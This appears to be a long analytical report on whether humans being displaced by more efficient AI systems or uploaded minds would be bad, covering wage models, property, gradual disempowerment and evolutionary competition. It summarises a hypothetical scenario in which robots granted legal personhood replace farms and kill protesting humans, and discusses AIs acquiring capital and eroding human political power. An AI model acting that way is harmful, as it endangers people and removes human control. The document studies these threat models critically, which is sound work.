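# Would It Be Bad if Humans Were Displaced for Being Inefficient?

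## What it means for humans to be displaced by inefficiency

Displacement by inefficiency is a hypothetical future in which humans dwindle or disappear because other agents use the same resources more productively. People need land, energy and food, which they earn, own or receive through others' goodwill. If machines can use the same land and energy to produce far more of what the economy rewards, using those resources to keep a person alive means giving up that extra output. Humans could be displaced this way without anyone hating them or planning their disappearance. Roboticists, economists and philosophers have discussed versions of this future since the late 1980s, usually with artificial intelligence or computer copies of human minds as the competitor, and they disagree about whether it would be bad.

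Displacement by inefficiency is different from a sudden catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) focuses on the human world ending in a "whimper", where intelligence and technology keep advancing without a cataclysm, but the things people value vanish along the way. It contrasts this with a "bang", which could come from causes such as engineered pathogens, nuclear arms races or self-enhancing AI with badly chosen goals.

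Displacement also differs from deliberate killing, though the motive can be the same. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2025) describes a superintelligent machine that kills everyone on Earth within a week and then harvests the atoms in their bodies for its own ends. Torres does not endorse this prediction. Both the machine and the competitors in a displacement story seek resources, but the machine kills to get them, while the competitors can outbid people for the farmland.

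Voluntary childlessness is harder to tell apart from displacement, because the two may look the same from the outside, with each generation smaller than the last. Torres points out that a birth rate that stays below replacement is enough to cause extinction, even if some people keep having children. The philosopher David Benatar calls an involuntary end a "killing-extinction" and a roughly voluntary one a "dying-extinction", and displacement fits neither label well. Nobody kills anyone, but a couple who stay childless because machines have bid up the price of food and housing haven't made the choice that the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement has in mind when it asks people to stop having children. How free their choice is depends on how poor they are. The definition leaves that open, so it covers both a gentle decline over centuries and one in which people go hungry.

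Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, distinguishes Going Extinct, the process, from Being Extinct, the state that follows. Almost everyone can object to a massacre because of the process. If humans were displaced gently, most of that objection would no longer apply, and the verdict would depend mainly on whether a world without humans would be worse, which philosophers disagree about.

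### Two kinds of inefficiency

To call humans "too inefficient" can mean that they produce too little, or that they enjoy too little.

Productive efficiency is output per unit of resources such as energy, land or matter. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* concerns this measure. It argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning technology that can replace human workers at every task, could push wages below what a person needs to survive.

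Welfare efficiency is well-being per unit of resources. In *‘Humanity’*, Elizabeth Finneron-Burns recounts an argument about welfare efficiency by fellow philosopher Derek Shiller. He supposes that artificial minds would live significantly better lives than people, and concludes that people should engineer their own extinction so the resources can go to those minds.

Productive efficiency and welfare efficiency can differ widely. *If Uploads Come First*, by the economist Robin Hanson (1994), considers "uploads", which are human minds copied into computers. Hanson calculated that, with molecular-scale mechanical computers, an upload could live in a body 7 millimetres tall, think and move about 260 times as fast as a person, and use about 16 watts, compared with roughly 100 for a human body. The upload would therefore do some 1,600 times as much thinking per watt. If an hour of that thinking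 feels as good as an hour of ordinary human life, the upload's welfare efficiency is higher by the same factor. If it feels like nothing, its welfare efficiency is zero, and if it feels like misery, the figure is negative. The upload's productive advantage is the same in all three cases.

So the two readings need separate defences, because the productive one is a forecast about what competition will do and the welfare one is a moral argument about what somebody ought to do. A person can accept either while rejecting the other. Being outcompeted in production also has no direct bearing on whether a life is worth living, and a pensioner, for example, may enjoy an afternoon in which they produce nothing.

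### Why losing the labour market isn't enough

In a July 2025 talk called "Can goodness compete?", the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that humans could not compete with advanced AI as workers. At the limit of what technology allows, Carlsmith expects non-biological labour to outperform biological labour at almost everything. Carlsmith is unconvinced by the reply that there will always be demand for human priests and poets, because that demand depends on a world full of humans who can still pay for them.

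Carlsmith distinguishes labour from the values that direct it and from the things those values are about. Suppose a parent hires a security guard to protect the children while they sleep. The guard supplies the labour, the parent's care for the children directs it, and the children are what the parent values. The children do no work and couldn't defend themselves, but they are safe because someone who can afford a guard wants them to be.

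An economy of machines could in principle work the same way. Carlsmith describes a world in which everyone has an AI assistant that makes money, fights wars if necessary, and brings back resources for its owner to spend on whatever the owner cares about. Carlsmith admits that this picture is strange, and it assumes that people can build AIs that reliably serve them. Still, it shows that human labour could be worthless while human values still guide what happens.

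Humans whose wages fall to zero would disappear only if they also owned too little to live on and nobody with resources to spare wanted to support them. Much of the disagreement about displacement is about these two extra conditions, which are easy to overlook. Carlsmith's deeper fear is that caring about people, or about anything besides growth, is a handicap against rivals with "locust-like" values, who want only to grow and consume resources as fast as they can.

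### Dying out and holding a shrinking share

If the extra conditions hold, at least in part, Bostrom says "outcompeted" could mean two things, only one of which involves extinction. The losers in his account are "eudaemonic agents", which remain conscious and pursue activities worth doing for their own sake, such as friendship, art, sport and conversation. Humans are eudaemonic agents, and an uploaded mind that still liked dancing would be one too. Bostrom compares some of these agents to hobbyists who grow their own vegetables when buying them would take less effort.

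Eudaemonic agents could die out, as usually happens when one organism outcompetes another. More single-minded rivals would gradually acquire their property until the eudaemonic agents had nothing left to live on. Or eudaemonic agents could survive indefinitely, perhaps without declining in number, but with an ever smaller share of the population and wealth.

Humans could get richer even as their share of wealth shrinks. If total wealth grew a thousandfold while the human part of it grew tenfold, humans would go from owning everything to owning one per cent, and with a steady population each of them would be ten times better off. Hanson expected something like this for people who don't want many copies of themselves, and warned them to prepare for leaving "a rich but marginalized lineage". After a conversation with Hanson, the economist Bryan Caplan described the same prospect in *What the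 Future Holds*, with humans still consuming well above subsistence while machines that vastly outnumber them earn only enough to subsist.

Bostrom thinks even this would be a disaster. He doubts that eudaemonic agents could stop stronger rivals from seizing their property in the long run, and if they couldn't, their shrinking share would be an early stage of dying out. Even if their property were safe, the rivals would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have gone to something more meaningful.

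The complaint about wasted resources depends on what the rivals are like, though. Bostrom stipulates that they lack either consciousness or any life beyond work. If the growing majority were happy, sociable minds, a falling human share would be hard to count as a loss on these grounds.

### Successors and kinds of extinction

Whether the displacement would be bad therefore depends on the successors, meaning the agents that hold the resources after humans are gone, whatever they are made of. In most of this literature, the successors are digital minds, or minds that run on computers. Some would be AIs that engineers built from scratch, and others would be uploads, which are computer models of human brains. In the process Bostrom describes, technicians would freeze a brain, slice it, and scan the slices at high resolution. Software would then reconstruct a three-dimensional map of the neurons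 and their connections, and a sufficiently powerful computer would run a model of the whole brain. Hanson compares this to moving a program onto a new kind of machine, which a programmer can do without understanding how the program works.

Hanson says some people will doubt that such a copy feels anything, but many others will believe it does because a good copy must act as if it feels. Whether it feels bears on its moral status. A being has moral status if what happens to it matters morally for its own sake. Most people think a dog has moral status and a spreadsheet doesn't. For Bostrom, what matters is whether a mind is conscious and has a welfare that can go well or badly, and it makes no fundamental moral difference whether the mind runs on neurons or silicon.

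Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, defines terms that help describe human displacement. Terminal extinction occurs if our species dies out forever. Final extinction occurs if it also leaves no successors. In one of Torres's examples, terminal extinction occurs without final extinction because computer scientists create a population of intelligent machines before *Homo sapiens* dwindles until no one is left. Torres adds "normative extinction" for the case where successors exist but lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness.

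Torres fiercely criticizes writers who would accept terminal extinction so long as the right successors were in place, but the terms are useful to both sides because "human extinction" is badly ambiguous without them. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, whom Torres quotes, use "human" to include any descendants with at least comparable moral status, biological or not. In that sense, the last member of our species could die without human extinction occurring. Finneron-Burns instead takes humanity to consist of human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing, so it ends if machines replace people, even machines that can do everything people can. In this report, "human" means a member of *Homo sapiens*, which leaves open how much the survival of that species matters.

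### From Moravec to Bostrom

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1988) gave the idea its best-known early statement in *Mind Children*. He predicted that machines would mature within a century into beings as complex as people, and that humanity would find itself "usurped by its own artificial progeny". *No Loyalty to DNA*, Brad Leithauser's (1989) review for *The New Yorker*, picked out the more economic-sounding prediction that "our DNA will find itself out of a job". Moravec was optimistic about this prospect. Hanson later made an economic argument that uploads can copy themselves quickly, that the ones willing to work for least multiply, and that wages therefore fall towards subsistence for uploads and ordinary humans alike. He was fairly optimistic too, arguing that total wealth would rise enough to make almost everyone better off if people spread their investments and governments behaved sensibly.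 Bostrom, who cites both, kept much of the mechanism but was pessimistic about the outcome, because the winners might be unconscious, or conscious and joyless, and in that case a rise in total wealth would be no comfort.

### Five test futures

These writers disagree partly because they picture different winners, so it helps to compare their views using the same examples. The five futures below, invented for this report, are deliberately simple and are not forecasts. In all of them, machines can do every job more cheaply than a person could.

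1. *Unconscious successors.* Machines that feel nothing hold everything. They may run factories, prove theorems and launch space probes, but nobody exists for whom any of this goes well or badly. No humans remain.
2. *Toiling successors.* The successors are conscious, and they do nothing but toil. No humans remain.
3. *Flourishing successors.* The successors are conscious and live very good lives, by whatever standard one uses for a good human life. No humans remain.
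4. *A human enclave.* Humans live well on a small, protected share of the world's resources. Unconscious agents hold the rest.
5. *Shared flourishing.* Humans and other minds flourish together, and between them they use most resources well.

The three futures without humans all involve terminal extinction, but none involves final extinction, because humans have successors in each. Unconscious successors would also amount to normative extinction for anyone who thinks successors ought to be conscious. The enclave is the most comfortable version of Bostrom's shrinking share, with the threat of expropriation ruled out by assumption. Shared flourishing need not involve displacement, but it serves as a comparison for the other four futures because "bad" often means "worse than what we could have had".

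Some of the comparisons isolate a single consideration. Flourishing successors and shared flourishing differ mainly in whether humans still exist, so anyone who thinks one is much better than the other is putting a lot of weight on humans as such. Toiling successors differ from unconscious ones in being conscious, but that isn't obviously an improvement, since only conscious workers can suffer.

The comparison between the enclave and flourishing successors is awkward. The enclave keeps people alive, but nearly everything else goes to agents who gain no well-being from it. Flourishing successors fill the world with good lives, but none of them are human. Someone who wants as much well-being as possible will greatly prefer the successors. Someone attached to the human species may still choose the enclave, but would then have to say how much lost well-being that attachment can justify.

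## How people could become too costly to sustain

The economic argument for displacement has three premises:

1. Machines become able to do every job.
2. Wages then fall below what it costs to keep a person alive.
3. People can't live on property or outside support either.

Economists have written most about wages, and some simple mathematics supports that part of the argument. The claim about property and support is easier to doubt, since many people already live without earning a wage.

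### Whether machines could do every job

AI can't do every job yet. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), the economist Philip Trammell cites a 2025 paper in which AI researchers' median forecast for the full automation of labour was soon after 2100. AI has improved so quickly since then that full automation may well come sooner. Whether people are displaced doesn't depend on the date, though. A more serious objection is that people might keep some jobs even if machines could do all of them.

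People might keep some jobs because automating them would use computing power that could do something else. The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, separates "bottleneck" work, without which the economy can't keep growing, from "supplementary" work, which can stay the same size while everything else expands. Growing food and producing energy are probably bottlenecks. Restrepo's examples of supplementary work include crafts, hospitality and academic economics. In the model, a growing economy eventually automates every bottleneck but may leave some supplementary work to people, because the computing power is more useful elsewhere. Fortune (2026) put this more bluntly, reporting that most of the work people do for a living isn't important enough to bother replacing.

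This should not reassure workers much, because employers in the model leave a job to people only while people cost less than the computing that would replace them. Anyone who won a large enough pay rise would lose the job to a machine.

People might also keep jobs because customers want a person. A concert with robot performers isn't quite a concert, even if the music is identical. Trammell shows that a mild taste of this kind could, in principle, send nearly all income to workers. Suppose a consumer's satisfaction is

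u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human-made ones. Machine-made goods can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and human-made goods only one, so the consumer could live very well without any human labour. But machines multiply and workers don't. If L stays at 1, and prices follow the value of the last unit consumed, human-made goods take about 9 per cent of spending when K is 1, about half when K is 5, and 99 per cent when K is 10. By that stage, the consumer has so many machine-made things that one more is nearly worthless.

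Trammell doesn't expect this to happen, because inventors create new goods as well as more of the old ones. Coca-Cola Original had over half of US soda sales in 1940 and has under a fifth today, having lost that share to new drinks. Economists in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have used the same formula to predict that singing would take over the economy once everybody had enough horses, cheese and yurts. Human-made goods also take time to enjoy. If machines provide far better entertainment, spending an evening at an ordinary play means missing something better, even when the ticket is free. Trammell concludes that the taste for human work will slow the fall in labour's share of income but probably won't reverse it.

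A shrinking share needn't mean lower pay, though. Trammell thinks the simplest models imply rising pay, but he accepts that pay could fall to zero. Whether people are displaced depends on how much food and shelter an hour's work will buy.

### How wages could fall below the cost of living

In his Epoch AI essay on subsistence wages, Matthew Barnett argues that if production needs something investors can't make more of, each extra worker adds less to output than the one before. AGI would let companies add workers about as fast as factories can make the hardware. In the short run, ordinary equipment and infrastructure might be scarce, since the world's computing power doubles every few years while doubling the US railway network would be a huge project. In the long run, Barnett expects land and energy to be scarce.

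A standard formula for an economy's output, the Cobb-Douglas production function, shows how this works:

Y = A · K^a · L^b · T^g, with a + b + g = 1

Here Y is output, A is the level of technology, K is capital such as buildings and tools, L is labour, and T is land, which stands in for everything in fixed supply. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. AGI workers count as labour because, by assumption, they can do whatever human workers do. In a competitive market, a worker's pay equals what one more worker adds to output:

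wage = b · A · K^a · L^(b−1) · T^g

If b is 0.6, roughly labour's share of income in the United States, and the supply of labour grows tenfold while everything else stays the same, the wage drops to about 40 per cent of its old level.

Capital wouldn't stand still for long, because robots can build factories. So suppose that investors build capital in step with labour, and every worker, human or machine, has as much equipment as before. K is then a constant multiple of L. Substituting that in, and using the fact that a + b − 1 equals −g, the wage varies as

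A · L^(−g)

If g is 0.1, a millionfold rise in labour multiplies the wage by 1,000,000^(−0.1), or about 0.25. Workers are as well equipped as before but earn about a quarter as much, because a million times as many of them share the same land. Technology would have to improve about fourfold to restore the original wage.

A fourfold increase isn't large. At 2 per cent a year it takes about 70 years, and AGI researchers would presumably shorten that. Barnett accepts that innovation could maintain or raise wages for many years after AGI arrives, but it can't do so forever. He calculates that productivity growth of just 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slows, nothing offsets the effect of adding more workers.

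In a purely human economy, starvation sets a lower limit on wages. If wages drop too low, workers die, labour becomes scarce, and wages recover to subsistence. Machines remove that limit because they can keep working for pay that wouldn't feed a person. Barnett guesses that there is about a 1 in 3 chance of human wages falling below subsistence before 2045, and about a 2 in 3 chance before 2125. These are personal estimates rather than results of the formula, and they allow for laws that protect human jobs, customers who prefer people, and a period when people don't fully trust AI managers.

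How far the wage falls depends heavily on g, which in a competitive economy is also the share of income that goes to the owners of land and other fixed resources. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put that share at around 5 per cent worldwide. A millionfold rise in labour would halve the wage if g were 0.05, but cut it to below 2 per cent of its old level if g were 0.3. Trammell and Patel think the resource share may stay low for a long time, but would presumably rise towards 100 per cent if solar panels and robot factories came to fill the world. A formula with a fixed g would then understate how far wages fall.

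The same formula shows how much land an hour's pay can rent. Dividing hourly pay by the rent on a hectare gives (b/g) · (T/L), which doesn't depend on technology. So if labour rises a millionfold, an hour's work rents a millionth as much land as before. Whether people can eat then depends on how much land it takes to produce food. A quarter of today's wage might buy plenty of food if factories can make it in very little space, but if food still comes from fields, people have to compete with machines for land.

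Restrepo is more optimistic about wages, concluding that AGI limits pay but doesn't drive it to zero. In his main model, computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs, and a worker's pay settles at or below the value of the computing needed to replace the worker. If the computing needed to do a nurse's shift sells for $90, hospitals won't pay a nurse more than $90 for the shift, and they would prefer to pay less.

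Restrepo also argues that total wages can't fall below their level before AGI. If they did, a group of workers could withdraw into a zone without AGI, produce what they used to, and add more to output there than the rest of the economy lost when they left. That gain wouldn't go unused in a competitive economy. The argument applies to workers as a group, so some people could still lose badly, for instance when AGI takes over the last task for which employers needed their particular skill.

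Restrepo acknowledges that this reasoning fails if production also needs other finite resources. The people in the zone without AGI would have to buy land and energy at prices set by the machine economy, and might not be able to afford them. This is the situation Barnett has in mind. If g is zero in the formula above, the wage stops falling no matter how many machines there are, which is close to Restrepo's result. Barnett and Restrepo mostly disagree about whether something essential will run short, and Restrepo expects AGI to help expand the supply of land and energy. On a finite planet, Barnett's assumption seems more likely to hold eventually, though that could take centuries.

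### Why comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a living

A common reply is that people will always have work because of comparative advantage. A person has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less of other things to do it than anyone else would, which can be true even of someone who is worse at everything. Tabarrok (2025), in *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*, points out that people of below-average ability have spent three centuries competing with growing numbers of people who are better than them at any task, and their incomes rose. A brilliant engineer who works on an assembly line can't also teach at a university, so it makes sense to leave the assembly line to somebody else.

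The principle is correct, but it doesn't determine how much the work pays. Suppose that in an hour a machine can draft 100 contracts or pack 10 crates, while a person can draft one contract or pack one crate. The person has a comparative advantage in packing, because the person gives up one contract to pack a crate, while the machine gives up ten. Each crate the person packs frees six minutes of machine time.

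If machines are scarce and contracts sell for $5, those six minutes are worth $50, and packing crates is a good job. But suppose anybody can get another machine for 50 cents an hour, including the cost of building it. The person's comparative advantage is the same, but nobody will pay more than 5 cents to save six minutes of machine time, so the person can earn at most 5 cents an hour.

Tabarrok is right that AGI would still face constraints, because intelligence won't be infinite or free. But as a commenter on the essay replied, it only has to be plentiful and cheaper than keeping a person alive. Comparative advantage will reliably keep people well paid only if machines stay scarce, and companies will have strong reasons to build more.

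The law makes people even more expensive to employ. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, observe that employers of humans must meet minimum wages, safety standards and social security contributions, while AI systems come with few such costs. A minimum wage would make the 5-cent job illegal. They also expect people and companies to stop investing in skills that machines are about to acquire, which would weaken workers before the machines arrive.

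Tabarrok's strongest evidence is the historical claim that workers have received 50 to 60 per cent of total income for at least 200 years, even though machines have taken over almost all the tasks that people did in 1800. Automation made goods cheaper, people spent what they saved on other things, and workers were needed to make those. Trammell and Patel agree about the past and explain it by tools' need for human hands. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so as hammers pile up, their value falls and the value of hands rises. A robot that can swing its own hammer removes the need for hands. The 200-year record comes from machines that needed workers, so it provides little evidence about machines that don't.

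### What happened to horses

Demand for horses also held up through earlier advances in transport before it collapsed. When canals opened in England, a horse could pull perhaps 50 times as much cargo by boat as by cart, and trade grew to match. Railways wiped out long-distance coaches on some routes within a few years, but passengers and freight still had to get to the station, and the number of horses working in transport in England quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. Trucks and tractors then replaced horses, and by 1960 the US horse population had fallen about 85 per cent from its peak. The economist Wassily Leontief thought the same might happen to human workers, but most economists have since rejected the comparison.

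The usual objection to comparing people with horses is that people can use new technology and horses can't. A farmer with a tractor ploughs far more than a farmer without one. This difference explains well why farmers prospered while their horses disappeared, but it will explain less about the future if tractors drive themselves.

Engines replaced horses even though horses had specialities. Horses could find their own fuel, reproduce, and get home in the dark with little steering, but farmers didn't value those abilities enough to pay for hay and a stable. This counts against another objection, that people have more room to specialise than horses did because engines beat horses by about the same margin at everything, while AI is far ahead of people at some tasks and only slightly ahead at others. Hay also got cheaper as tractors spread, its price falling by half between 1910 and 1930, and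 farmers still replaced their horses. AI would therefore have to reduce the cost of keeping a person faster than it reduces what that person can earn, so cheaper food alone isn't enough.

The horse analogy is weaker as a guide to what happens after the work runs out. Horses couldn't own shares, vote, or decide whether to have foals. Their numbers fell because people controlled their breeding and had less reason to breed them, and many farmers kept their old animals after buying a tractor. People decide for themselves whether to have children, and poverty hasn't generally stopped them. The history of horses shows that a useful worker can become uneconomic after centuries of surviving new machines, but we can't infer from it what would happen to workers who own capital.

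### Whether people could live on what they own

Despite the forecast about wages, Barnett is broadly optimistic about human welfare and expects that people could live comfortably on investments, government support or charity.

The land shortage that ruins workers would also make landowners rich. In the example with g at 0.1 and technology unchanged, a millionfold rise in labour raises total output about 250,000-fold. Land still receives a tenth of income, so rents rise by the same factor. Someone who owned an average plot would lose three-quarters of their wage but gain far more in rent. Restrepo argues more generally that wages and land rents combined would still rise, so AGI can't make people collectively worse off while they own the land.

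Human wealth is unevenly distributed. Trammell and Patel report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and that 42 per cent own no shares. About half of the poorer half's wealth is property, typically all or part of their own home. A cheap house is a bad investment for an automated future, since robots don't need housing and much of a house's price reflects the building itself or its closeness to other people. The price of the median US house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana, which might one day suit solar panels very well, but few people have sold their home to buy such land.

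Still, modest savings could provide a substantial income in a rich economy. Trammell and Patel think interest rates under full automation would probably be many times higher than 5 per cent. At 50 per cent, $20,000 in savings would bring in $10,000 a year. Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* calls the economic argument "unconvincing as stated", because even when human labour is worthless, a small fraction of people will by default own capital that brings in significant income. That is a good reason to doubt that everybody would starve, but it doesn't help a family with no savings unless one of those owners chooses to share.

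Trammell and Patel worry more about inequality than about starvation. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, where everybody has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. In a fully automated economy, Trammell and Patel suggest, the figure might settle at about 0.95 even if everybody saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The rich would probably save more and earn higher returns, so it could keep climbing. Today, somebody who squanders an inheritance can get a job, but with no wages to earn, a spending spree could impoverish all of a family's later generations.

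Even people who keep their savings may find that growth helps them much less with land than with goods like phones and shirts, which become trivially cheap compared with total income. In the formula, land always earns the fraction g of output. If people need a tenth of the world's land for crops, and g is 0.1, the rent on their fields comes to 1 per cent of everything the economy produces, and that share would stay the same if the economy were a million times bigger. People could easily afford this rent if together they owned 5 per cent of the world's wealth, but if they owned only a thousandth of it, they would need another way to make food.

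In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Beren Millidge argues that humans could lose their dominance even if they start out owning all the capital and nobody breaks the law. Millidge compares humans to the landed aristocracy, who owned almost all the capital when the Industrial Revolution began. New industrial fortunes still overtook theirs. The comparison is better evidence that humans could lose influence than that they could fail to survive, because the aristocrats who lost their economic dominance didn't go hungry, and many of their families still own their houses.

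In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that economists in these debates often leave their key assumptions unstated. He asks why anyone should expect property rights to last, or expect AIs not to acquire capital of their own. In Trammell and Patel's scenario, heirs and investors stay rich because the law keeps recognising their claims and the machines remain somebody's property. If AIs could own themselves, they could save and reinvest like any other patient investor, including the money a human family would spend on groceries.

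### When governments no longer need people

Property, pensions and welfare payments all depend on a state that will enforce them. People who lose their wages depend more on that state, because they can no longer work to replace lost savings or a lost pension, and may not be able to eat without them.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and markets treat people fairly well today partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but largely because governments and markets need people to function. A shopper can get coffee because farmers, truck drivers and baristas want money, and the shopper earned that money by doing something useful for someone else. Governments need workers to pay taxes and soldiers to obey orders. Even brutal regimes have had to keep most of their people alive, since a state without farmers or soldiers collapses. A government that got most of its revenue from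 taxes on AI profits would have much less reason to listen to its citizens.

They call this loss of leverage "gradual disempowerment" and distinguish relative from absolute forms, much as Bostrom separates a shrinking share from dying out. In relative disempowerment, people may live comfortably, perhaps on dividends or a basic income, while machines make more and more decisions and the economy serves human wants less and less. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a world that looks rich on paper. Machines might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or the economy might stop maintaining the supply chains they rely on. Relative disempowerment needn't lead to the absolute kind, as the dukes show.

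Kulveit and colleagues argue that people may not be able to vote to stop this, because losing economic power makes it harder to use political power. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the profits on lobbying and on shaping public opinion, and the resulting laws increase their profits further. This can happen without anyone intending it, because managers who insist on keeping people involved lose business to managers who don't.

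This argument is plausible, but it describes pressures without establishing how strong they are. Most rich countries already spend heavily on retired people who will never work again. Their position differs somewhat from that of a species in which nobody works, because retired people have working relatives and today's workers expect to need pensions themselves. But people also support one another because they care, and much of that care would survive the end of wages. Supporters of the argument need to explain why it would weaken as society got richer.

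Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive full automation, because power can come from being able to destroy things as well as from being needed to produce them, and AI may spread destructive abilities widely. They suggest that a society might deliberately give its citizens enough power to demand a say in its laws, much as people started going to the gym when their work no longer kept them fit. The suggestion is ingenious but alarming, because a population that can threaten its rulers with engineered viruses can also release those viruses. A state with a loyal robot army might also prefer to disarm its citizens before they could threaten it.

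*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out another assumption, that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose their power. Mass unemployment could bring strikes, riots or a change of government long before machines could run the world alone, and a country in turmoil may not be able to build data centres on schedule. The slower the process, the more chances people have to interrupt it. But they would have to act while they were still useful, and early on a thriving economy might give them little reason to.

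### Farmland turned over to machines

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) includes a short story in which displacement by inefficiency ends in omnicide, the killing of all or almost all humans. Critch, a computer scientist, and Tsimerman, a mathematician, classify omnicides by who, if anyone, intends them, and they use the story as an example of one that nobody intends. They present it as a possibility to avoid, not a forecast.

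The story begins with AI handling business correspondence. Humanoid robots arrive soon afterwards. They help with laundry and accounts, listen patiently and keep secrets. Many people come to see their robots as friends, and some call the robots' treatment slavery. Governments begin to grant robots legal rights, and in some places robots can run for office. By 2030, fleets of unionised robots have joined the workforce as legal persons, and they soon outperform people at almost everything. Before long they also make up most of the world's consumers and voters.

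Then landowners in one region after another replace crops with solar panels and other machine infrastructure, which pay better. Food runs short. In some places pollution rises to levels that poison people but don't harm machines. People protest, but they have almost no money or votes, and the moral case for preserving humans has little political influence. When some of them turn to violence, the machines kill them as pests. Within a few years of the worldwide abandonment of farming, most of the remaining humans have died of starvation or other side effects of the machine economy.

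The story contains all three premises, and the one about property and politics causes most of the harm. Robots can do every job by 2030, but people go hungry because the robots also own their earnings and outvote everyone else. Granting robots full legal personhood, which begins in the story as an act of kindness, takes away both people's claim on the robots' earnings and their political control. If people had kept ownership of the machines, or just of the farmland, a high price for solar sites would have made them rich.

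Some details are hard to believe. The robots pledge to donate their earnings to charity, but apparently no charity buys anyone bread. Landowners everywhere give up farming even though hungry people with any savings would pay a great deal for food. And the deaths aren't entirely unintended, since somebody decides to shoot the protesters. Each of these could have an explanation, but together they suggest that a difference in productivity could starve a whole species in a few years only if almost nobody with resources cared whether people eat.

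Critch and Tsimerman leave out extinction through infertility or falling birth rates because they consider killing more abrupt and so more urgent to prevent, and they apologise in case the omission is a moral failing. Low birth rates would be a gentler route to extinction. Trammell mentions an argument by the economist Yanagimoto that people are having fewer children partly because raising a child is about as much fun as it ever was, while the other things they could do with the time keep getting better. Full automation could widen that gap even for people with comfortable incomes and secure property. In that case, machines would take over the wheat fields after most of the people those fields fed were already gone.

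## Why competition may select against what people value

If machines displaced humans, people might still hope that the machines would carry on whatever was best about us. Competition has a good record. Over roughly four billion years it turned single cells into animals that feel, talk and do mathematics, and in the past two centuries life has become longer and richer for billions of people. Bostrom uses the name "Panglossian view" for the belief that this record gives us good grounds to expect more of the same, whether genes, ideas or machines are evolving. The name comes from Dr Pangloss in Voltaire's *Candide*, who thinks everything is for the best. Bostrom has two objections to this view.

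### Why past progress is weak evidence

Much of the progress may have been luck. Suppose that on 99.9 per cent of the planets where life begins, it dies out before observers evolve. All observers then live on the remaining planets and look back on an unbroken run of success. They would see the same thing if life almost always succeeded, so we can't tell from our own history how likely that success was. Bostrom calls this an observation selection effect, because evidence can come only from planets with observers.

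This objection works better against the biological record than against the recent human one. If living standards had fallen since 1800, plenty of people would still be around to notice, so the selection effect can't explain the rise. For the last two centuries, Bostrom needs the second objection, that a trend can be real, and even close to inevitable, and still stop.

A reader commenting on *Moloch and the Pareto Optimal Frontier*, an essay about competition and human values, suggests how competition could come to select against what people value. While technology is improving, a society can become both more competitive and more pleasant to live in, as happened with railways. Once inventors have found nearly everything there is to find, a society can become more competitive only by giving up something its members care about. If that's right, centuries of improvement would come first even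 if things eventually went badly, so the improvement we have seen isn't very reassuring.

### Desires that evolution hasn't caught up with

A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would give sperm banks all the sperm they would take. Hardly anyone does this, and couples in rich countries often have far fewer children than they could support. Bostrom concludes that humanity is in an "evolutionary disequilibrium". Our desires evolved when wanting sex was enough to produce children, and they don't maximise anyone's offspring now that we have contraception.

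If technology and society stayed as they are now for long enough, people would evolve desires that led them to have more children, because those who wanted huge families or hated birth control would leave more descendants than everyone else. Culture could have the same effect faster. Bostrom cites the Hutterites, a Christian sect that opposes birth control and whose women had nine children on average. If all those children survived and stayed in the sect, its population would grow about 1,800-fold in five generations.

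Average income can rise only while the economy grows faster than the population. In 1798 the economist Thomas Malthus argued that population growth would keep cancelling out economic gains and hold most people near subsistence. Two centuries of rising incomes don't necessarily refute him. Bostrom attributes them partly to two limits on population growth, neither of which has to last: people don't want as many children as they could have, and human children take about 15 years to grow up.

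Hanson's essay *The Past and Future of Good and Evil* argues that wealth, health and peace have weakened the pressure on cultures to compete, and that people have drifted back towards the attitudes of foragers, including the belief that a community should restrain competition to protect its shared values. If Hanson is right, some of what we now value depends on easy times and is less likely to survive when times get harder, even though it is no less valuable.

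### Minds that can copy themselves

Uploads would remove the second brake at once. An upload can reproduce as soon as it has another computer, and the copy is immediately a skilled adult. Bostrom thinks an upload population could double every few days or faster. Even at one doubling a week, a single upload would have more copies after 33 weeks than there are people alive today. A government that promised every upload a minimum income and let them copy themselves freely would soon go bankrupt, however fast its economy grew.

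Settling space wouldn't help for long. If settlers spread out in every direction at the speed of light, the territory they have reached after time t is a sphere whose volume grows as t³. Bostrom gives the rate at which they gain new territory, which grows as t². A population that copies itself without limit grows exponentially, as e^(rt), where r is the growth rate. Exponential growth eventually overtakes any fixed power of t, even if each doubling takes decades rather than a week. Between year 1,000 and year 1,100 of such an expansion, the settled volume would grow by about a third, while a population that doubled every 25 years would grow sixteenfold.

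Average income would then fall until most uploads could pay for little beyond their hardware and electricity. This could happen even if very few uploads wanted to multiply. If one upload in a million liked making copies, and its line doubled weekly while the number of other uploads stayed the same, its line would outnumber all the others within 20 weeks. The exceptions to the low incomes would be the rich but marginal families Hanson described, who own a lot and make few copies.

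Everyone else would find it harder to afford small pleasures. Suppose one upload works all the time and an equally skilled one spends a tenth of its time telling jokes. If both have the same running costs, the first can cover them while charging 10 per cent less an hour. If customers care only about price, the second has to stop telling jokes, live on savings, or switch itself off.

### What a virus lost in a test tube

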